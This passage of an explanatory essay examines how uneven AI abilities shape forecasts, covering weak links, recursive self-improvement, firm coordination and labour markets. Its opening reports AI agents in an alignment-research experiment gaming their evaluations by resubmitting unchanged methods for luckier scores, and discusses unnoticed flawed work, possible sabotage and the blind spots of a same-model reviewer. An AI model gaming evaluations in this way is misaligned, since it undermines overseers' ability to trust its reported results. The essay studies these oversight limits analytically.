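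That condition is the main limit on the experiment. The agents' work was checked mostly by tests that people had chosen in advance. Where no such test exists, the agents have nothing to aim for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both they and people miss. This could happen even if no AI tried to sabotage the research, and people would then trust an unsafe system.

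The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model did most of the checking that did not rely on tests. It reviewed the agents' code before training and examined suspected cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents is the most likely to share their blind spots.

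### Advancing safety abilities early

Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than other abilities. Agents in their experiment could try hundreds of ideas because the failures showed up in short tests. Some dangerous failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer to evaluate.

Because AI's abilities may stay uneven, Toner wants people to push hard now on using AI for safety research and for defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, in the hope that these will be among its leading abilities. If AI improved evenly, she says, it might make sense to wait for better models first.

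The opposing view is that general progress will supply these abilities anyway. In a common version that Toner describes, AI that can automate AI research will use that skill to fix whatever it is bad at. The Anthropic experiment gives this view some support, because the agents ran on a general-purpose model and did not benefit from human ideas about where to start. So does the debate result of Engels and colleagues, in which judging improved with general ability.

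But better checking is not enough if producing improves faster. In the earlier example, if A's checking score rose from 400 to 1,000 and its producing score rose to 1,400, A would still find only 9 percent of its own flaws. General progress would solve the problem only if it improved checking at least as much as producing, and the evidence that it does comes from short tasks with known answers.

Waiting also makes AI checkers harder to test, regardless of these growth rates. People can measure how reliable a checker is by giving it work whose flaws they already know. As AI surpasses them in more domains, they will have fewer hard test cases and will increasingly have to trust checkers on problems where nobody can grade the answers.

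## Forecasting when one superhuman ability lags behind the rest

Checking is one step in most long projects, along with having ideas, designing tests and running them. Even if an AI did every step better than people, a step where its lead was small could take up most of the remaining time. Economists call a necessary step a weak link when its slowness or poor quality limits the output of the whole process. To predict how much AI will speed up drug discovery, or AI research itself, forecasters need to know its lead over people at each step as well as its average lead.

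### The speed of a whole process

Let fᵢ be the share of a project's time that step i takes when people do it, and let sᵢ be how many times as fast AI makes that step. If the project used to take T days, step i took fᵢT days and now takes fᵢT / sᵢ. Adding up the new times and dividing the old total by the new one gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / Σ(fᵢ / sᵢ)

The overall speed-up is the harmonic mean of the steps' speed-ups, weighted by the time each step used to take. Computer engineers use a version of this formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine.

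Suppose a project takes people 100 days, in five steps of 20 days each. An AI does four of the steps 100 times as fast as people and the fifth three times as fast. The four fast steps take 0.2 days each and the slow one takes 6.7, for a total of about 7.5 days. The AI finishes the project about 13 times as fast as people, although the five speed-ups average 81. An AI that was only 14 times as fast as people at every step would finish sooner.

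Doubling the speed of the fifth step, which is the slowest, raises the overall speed-up from 13 to 24. Doubling the speed of the other four raises it only to 14, and it would be only 15 if they took no time. The table shows the overall speed-up as the fifth step improves and the others stay at 100.

| Speed-up of the fifth step | Overall speed-up | Share of the remaining time spent on the fifth step |
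|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 96% |
| 3 | 13 | 89% |
| 6 | 24 | 81% |
| 12 | 41 | 68% |
| 100 | 100 | 20% |

In the first row, the AI is no faster than people at the fifth step. Most of the acceleration comes after it overtakes them at that step, so a forecaster who knows when an AI will catch up with people in its last weak area still knows little about when the process will reach full speed.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that all of them are necessary, and that the project needs as much of each as before. Reorganizing the work can make all three false. If three laboratories could share the slow step equally, it would take 2.2 days and the project would be 33 times as fast. The AI could also do more of the work it is fast at. If twice as much work on the other four steps halved the number of experiments needed in the fifth, the project would be about 20 times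 as fast.

An organization that works like an assembly line may gain less than the formula suggests. If each step has its own staff and equipment, people can complete a project every 20 days, because five projects are under way at once. With the AI, the slow step still takes 6.7 days per project, so the organization completes only three times as many projects as before, even though it finishes each one 13 times as fast. To do better, it would have to move resources to the slow step.

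Progress may be limited by something other than a lagging ability. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick points out that even if AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, clinical trials still need patients, who take time to recruit, treat and monitor, and regulators still have to review the applications. An AI that was superhuman in every domain might design better trials and need fewer of them, but it could not speed up the appearance of a side effect that takes five years to develop.

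The same reasoning applies to whole economies. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economist Charles Jones found that standard growth models can predict explosive growth once AI automates most tasks, but that the outcome depends on which weak links remain.

### Speeding up AI research

The speed of AI research matters especially to forecasts because faster research could bring many other abilities sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures, many of which AI companies reported about themselves. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey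 gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times.

A large gain at one step can produce a much smaller gain overall. If writing code took 30 percent of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, with everything else unchanged, the engineer would work only about 1.4 times as fast. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since more code is not always better. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They add that research output rises less than researchers' productivity, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments.

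These figures also come from systems that are still below human level at some tasks. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they often fail at complex debugging. People have to do the steps that AI can't, and those steps go no faster than before.

Faster research can also feed on itself. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms make the next AI better. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or more computing power. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. In a simplified version of their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

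(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. The middle factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

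The actual gain per point seems to be lower than 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made research four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 percent per point, research would be about nine times as productive.

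Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a strong loop can stall at a weak link. Suppose that training an AI involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A is given by:

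1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This has the same form as the speed-up formula, with computing costs in place of time. If each process costs 50 units and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency about doubles. A further 1 percent improvement in that process would then save about 0.01 percent of the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process, and it can also end because a process reaches its ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

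The loop needs only the abilities that contribute to AI research. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while abilities that matter more to the wider economy improve slowly for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. A forecaster who extrapolated from programming would then expect economic change too early. But progress could also spread suddenly to other abilities, for example if an AI working on a narrow problem discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

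Gains also take time to feed back into faster research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay and allows that the development process may pass on only part of the potential gain.

### Skilled AI that coordinates poorly

A weak link can limit the quality of work as well as its speed. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg model this for firms that employ people, AI or both. They distinguish competence, which is skill at the tasks, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as a firm grows.

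Their main example has two tasks, coding and writing. If a firm's average skills at these are y₁ and y₂, its competence L is their harmonic mean:

L = 2 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Working alone, each has a competence of only 1.8, because the weak skill limits the strong one. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more competent than either worker alone but less competent than the firm.

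Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, m, and their average coordination, c:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand over work. Output per worker is highest at a size of:

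m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At the coordination of coders and writers, 0.75, the best firm size is six. It would be 34 at a coordination of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for m*, so more skilled workers raise a firm's output without changing its best size.

Imas, Koh and Legg then add AI to an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are weak at both tasks, scoring 1 at each, but strong at coordination, scoring 0.97. Firms can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each, and anyone who doesn't take a job gets the equivalent of 0.25. There are two markets, a very large one and a niche one with limited demand. The table shows the results for four kinds of AI, each equally good at both tasks.

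| AI in the economy | AI's task skill | AI's coordination | Coders and writers employed | Their pay | Coordinators employed | Coordinators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12 | 4.15 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person | 1.69 | 0.78 | 12 | 2.90 | 2 | 1.30 |
| Highly skilled, average coordination | 12 | 0.78 | 12 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Average skill, coordinates very well | 1.69 | 1.60 | 12 | 0.41 | About 1 | 0.25 |
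| Highly skilled, coordinates very well | 12 | 1.05 | 12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.25 |

The highly skilled AI with average coordination beats everyone at both tasks. Each copy produces about seven times as much as one of the average AI, but the best size for an all-AI firm is still about seven copies. All fourteen people keep working. The coders and writers form two human firms of six in the niche market, while the coordinators join AI firms in the large market. Everyone earns much less than before, and the coordinators now earn more than the specialists.

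Most of a coordinator's pay comes from the AI's weakness at coordination. A coordinator has a twelfth of an AI copy's task skill, which is worth about 0.08 to an AI firm. The coordinator also improves the firm's coordination, which is worth another 0.39, for a total of about 0.48.

But this AI is not superhuman in every domain, because the human coordinators are better at coordination. If its coordination rose to 0.98, it would surpass everyone at everything, though only barely at coordination. The formulas then give a best size of about 87 copies for an all-AI firm, and output per copy would rise from 35 to about 62. A human coordinator would be worth only about 0.04 to such a firm, far less than the 0.25 the coordinator could get without a job, so coordinators could no longer make a living from the AI's relative weakness. Coordination would still limit the size of AI firms, however, so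 a small further improvement would matter a great deal.

Once the AI's coordination exceeds 1, one giant AI firm takes over the large market. With the most capable AI in the table, coders and writers still have jobs in the niche market, but their pay is only slightly above 0.25. Imas, Koh and Legg describe this only for an AI close to the threshold and don't model employment if the AI improves further.

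They stress that their results are not forecasts. They chose the numbers for illustration, and regulation or competition between AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over a real market. But the distinction between competence and coordination seems relevant to current systems. They cite an estimate by Ord (2026) which implies that doubling the number of AI agents on a problem raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent. This estimate probably understates the value of AI teams, because it doesn't count the time the teams save.

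### Comparative advantage and cheap copies

People can sometimes gain from working alongside an AI that is better than they are at everything, because they can still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. Whoever gives up the least other output to produce something has a comparative advantage in producing it. The numbers below are invented.

| Worker | Bug fixes per hour | Lesson plans per hour | Bug fixes given up per lesson plan |
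|---|---|---|---|
| AI copy | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as a person at fixing bugs and 10 times as productive at writing lesson plans. But the AI gives up five bug fixes for each lesson plan it writes, while a person gives up only half of one, so the person has the comparative advantage in lesson plans. If the AI moves one hour from lesson plans to bug fixes, it produces 100 more fixes and 20 fewer plans. If ten people each move an hour the other way, they produce 20 more plans and 10 fewer fixes. Together they produce 90 more bug fixes and the same number of lesson plans.

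This gain depends on the AI's unevenness. If it were 100 times as productive as people at both tasks, it would, like them, give up half a bug fix for each lesson plan, and nobody would gain from the exchange. A relative weakness in a superhuman AI can therefore benefit people even if they can't use it to beat the AI.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument that compares people to ants. An AI might find it worthwhile to trade with much weaker beings, because time it spends on one task can't be spent on another.

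The objection is that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $50 an hour, and each copy writes 20 lesson plans in that time. A person takes ten hours to write that many, so nobody would pay the person more than $5 an hour. If a copy cost $1 an hour, the limit would be 10 cents an hour.

Copies could become cheap quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms could divide the computing cost of a fixed AI task by at least four each year. At that rate, an hour of a copy's work that costs $50 today would cost about 5 cents in five years, and an hour of the person's work would be worth half a cent.

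The relevant cost of using the AI for a task is what its computing power could earn elsewhere. If computing power were scarce and an hour of the AI's time could earn $1,000 in medical research, nobody would use that hour to write 20 lesson plans for less than $50 each. A person who writes two plans an hour could therefore earn up to $100 an hour. How much people could earn depends on whether the supply of computing power grows faster than the demand for it.

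Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion about the long run. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, and separates the bottleneck work that growth depends on from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. They stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

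In a simple version of his model, wages can hold steady while that share collapses. Suppose all human work is worth one unit of computing power, and the economy's computers supply one more unit. Workers then receive half of all income. If the computers grow to supply 1,000 units and human work is still worth one, workers receive about 0.1 percent of income, even though their pay has not changed.

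Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power may go to more important work, such as reducing existential risks. Today's jobs would be secure only while that more important work left too little computing power to automate them.

*Organizing Intelligence* shows that this protection fails if AI surpasses every possible combination of people in both competence and coordination, and a copy of the AI costs no more than the lowest wage people will accept. Firms then employ only AI. People might still have a comparative advantage, but no firm would pay them a wage they would accept.

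Other economists doubt that human work would become so unimportant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that growth would depend on human verification, and that people would still need to set goals, check results and take legal responsibility for them. If an AI were superhuman in every domain, the argument about responsibility would be stronger than the one about checking, since another AI could check better than a person, but a law or a customer can require a human signature however good the machine is.

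*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work, which may be harder to automate than mental work. It finds that people could keep a positive share of income even with unlimited growth in computing power, as long as they still do some of the essential physical tasks. This may describe a long transition, but it wouldn't apply to an AI with cheap robots that outperformed people at those tasks. For that case, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving a small part of the extra output to workers whose labour has lost value.

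### Average, weakest link or order of arrival

An AI's average lead over people is useful for forecasting work that consists of separate tasks. A company that sells translations, tutoring and code reviews can earn more from each as AI gets better at it, and slow progress in tutoring doesn't hold back the translations. The average is misleading for a project that needs every step, because slow progress on one step can hold back the whole project.

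For such a project, the forecaster should track how much of the remaining time each step takes. In the five-step example, the slow step takes 89 percent of that time, so making it 1 percent faster makes the whole project about 0.89 percent faster. Making any other step 1 percent faster makes the project less than 0.03 percent faster. Companies can measure these shares without knowing how far the AI exceeds people at each step.

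Mollick advises people to watch bottlenecks instead of benchmarks. He calls a single problem that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a term he takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. For example, AI could already summarize documents well, but it had to make slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When image generation improved enough to draw whole slides, AI presentations suddenly became much better, even though the summarizing had hardly changed.

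A bottleneck can be very small. *The Shape of AI* describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical research reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of human labour. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data. This limitation caused less than 1 percent of its errors but prevented full automation, and a forecaster who looked only at accuracy would have missed it.

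The order in which abilities arrive can change a forecast even when the final abilities are the same. Suppose the AI in the five-step example first becomes 100 times as fast at four steps, and later three times as fast at the fifth. The project becomes 4.8 times as fast as it was originally, and then 13 times as fast. In the opposite order, it becomes only 1.2 times as fast before reaching 13, so progress would look disappointing until shortly before a twelvefold jump.

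The order in which an AI's abilities improve also affects how suddenly people lose their jobs. In one version of their example, Imas, Koh and Legg raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1. When the AI already coordinates well and its task skill rises from 3 to 3.3, the number of coders and writers with jobs falls smoothly from about 4.6 to zero. When its task skill stays at 4 and its coordination improves instead, all twelve keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, then all lose them at once. Tests of task skill would not predict these losses, because task skill would not be changing. Imas, Koh and Legg therefore want researchers to measure how output grows with the number of AI copies, as well as how well each copy works alone.

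### If the lag is brief

The opposing view is that AI improves so quickly that forecasters can ignore a lagging ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also expect that any task that still needs human workers will become an economic bottleneck, which would increase the pressure to automate it. There would be the same pressure to speed up a step where AI was already superhuman but slow.

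The speed-up formula can convert a lag into a delay. Suppose the speed-up at every step doubles every four months. An AI that initially speeds up four steps 100-fold and the fifth 3-fold needs 2.9 doublings, or almost a year, to make the whole project 100 times as fast. An AI that initially speeds up every step 100-fold reaches that speed at the start. The uneven AI would reach every later overall speed about a year after the even one, although the ratio between its best and worst steps would never change. Someone forecasting the economy of 2050 could reasonably ignore a one-year delay.

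The delay is much longer if the slow step also improves slowly. If its speed-up doubled only every two years, the project would take more than five years to become 100 times as fast, even if the other four steps took no time at all. Steps that depend on clinical trials, construction or public decisions are the most likely to improve slowly.

A short lag can also matter more when everything else is moving quickly. At 13 times the old pace, a year brings 13 years' worth of research. If a method for detecting dangerous AI behaviour arrived a year late, the systems it was meant to monitor could already have changed a great deal.
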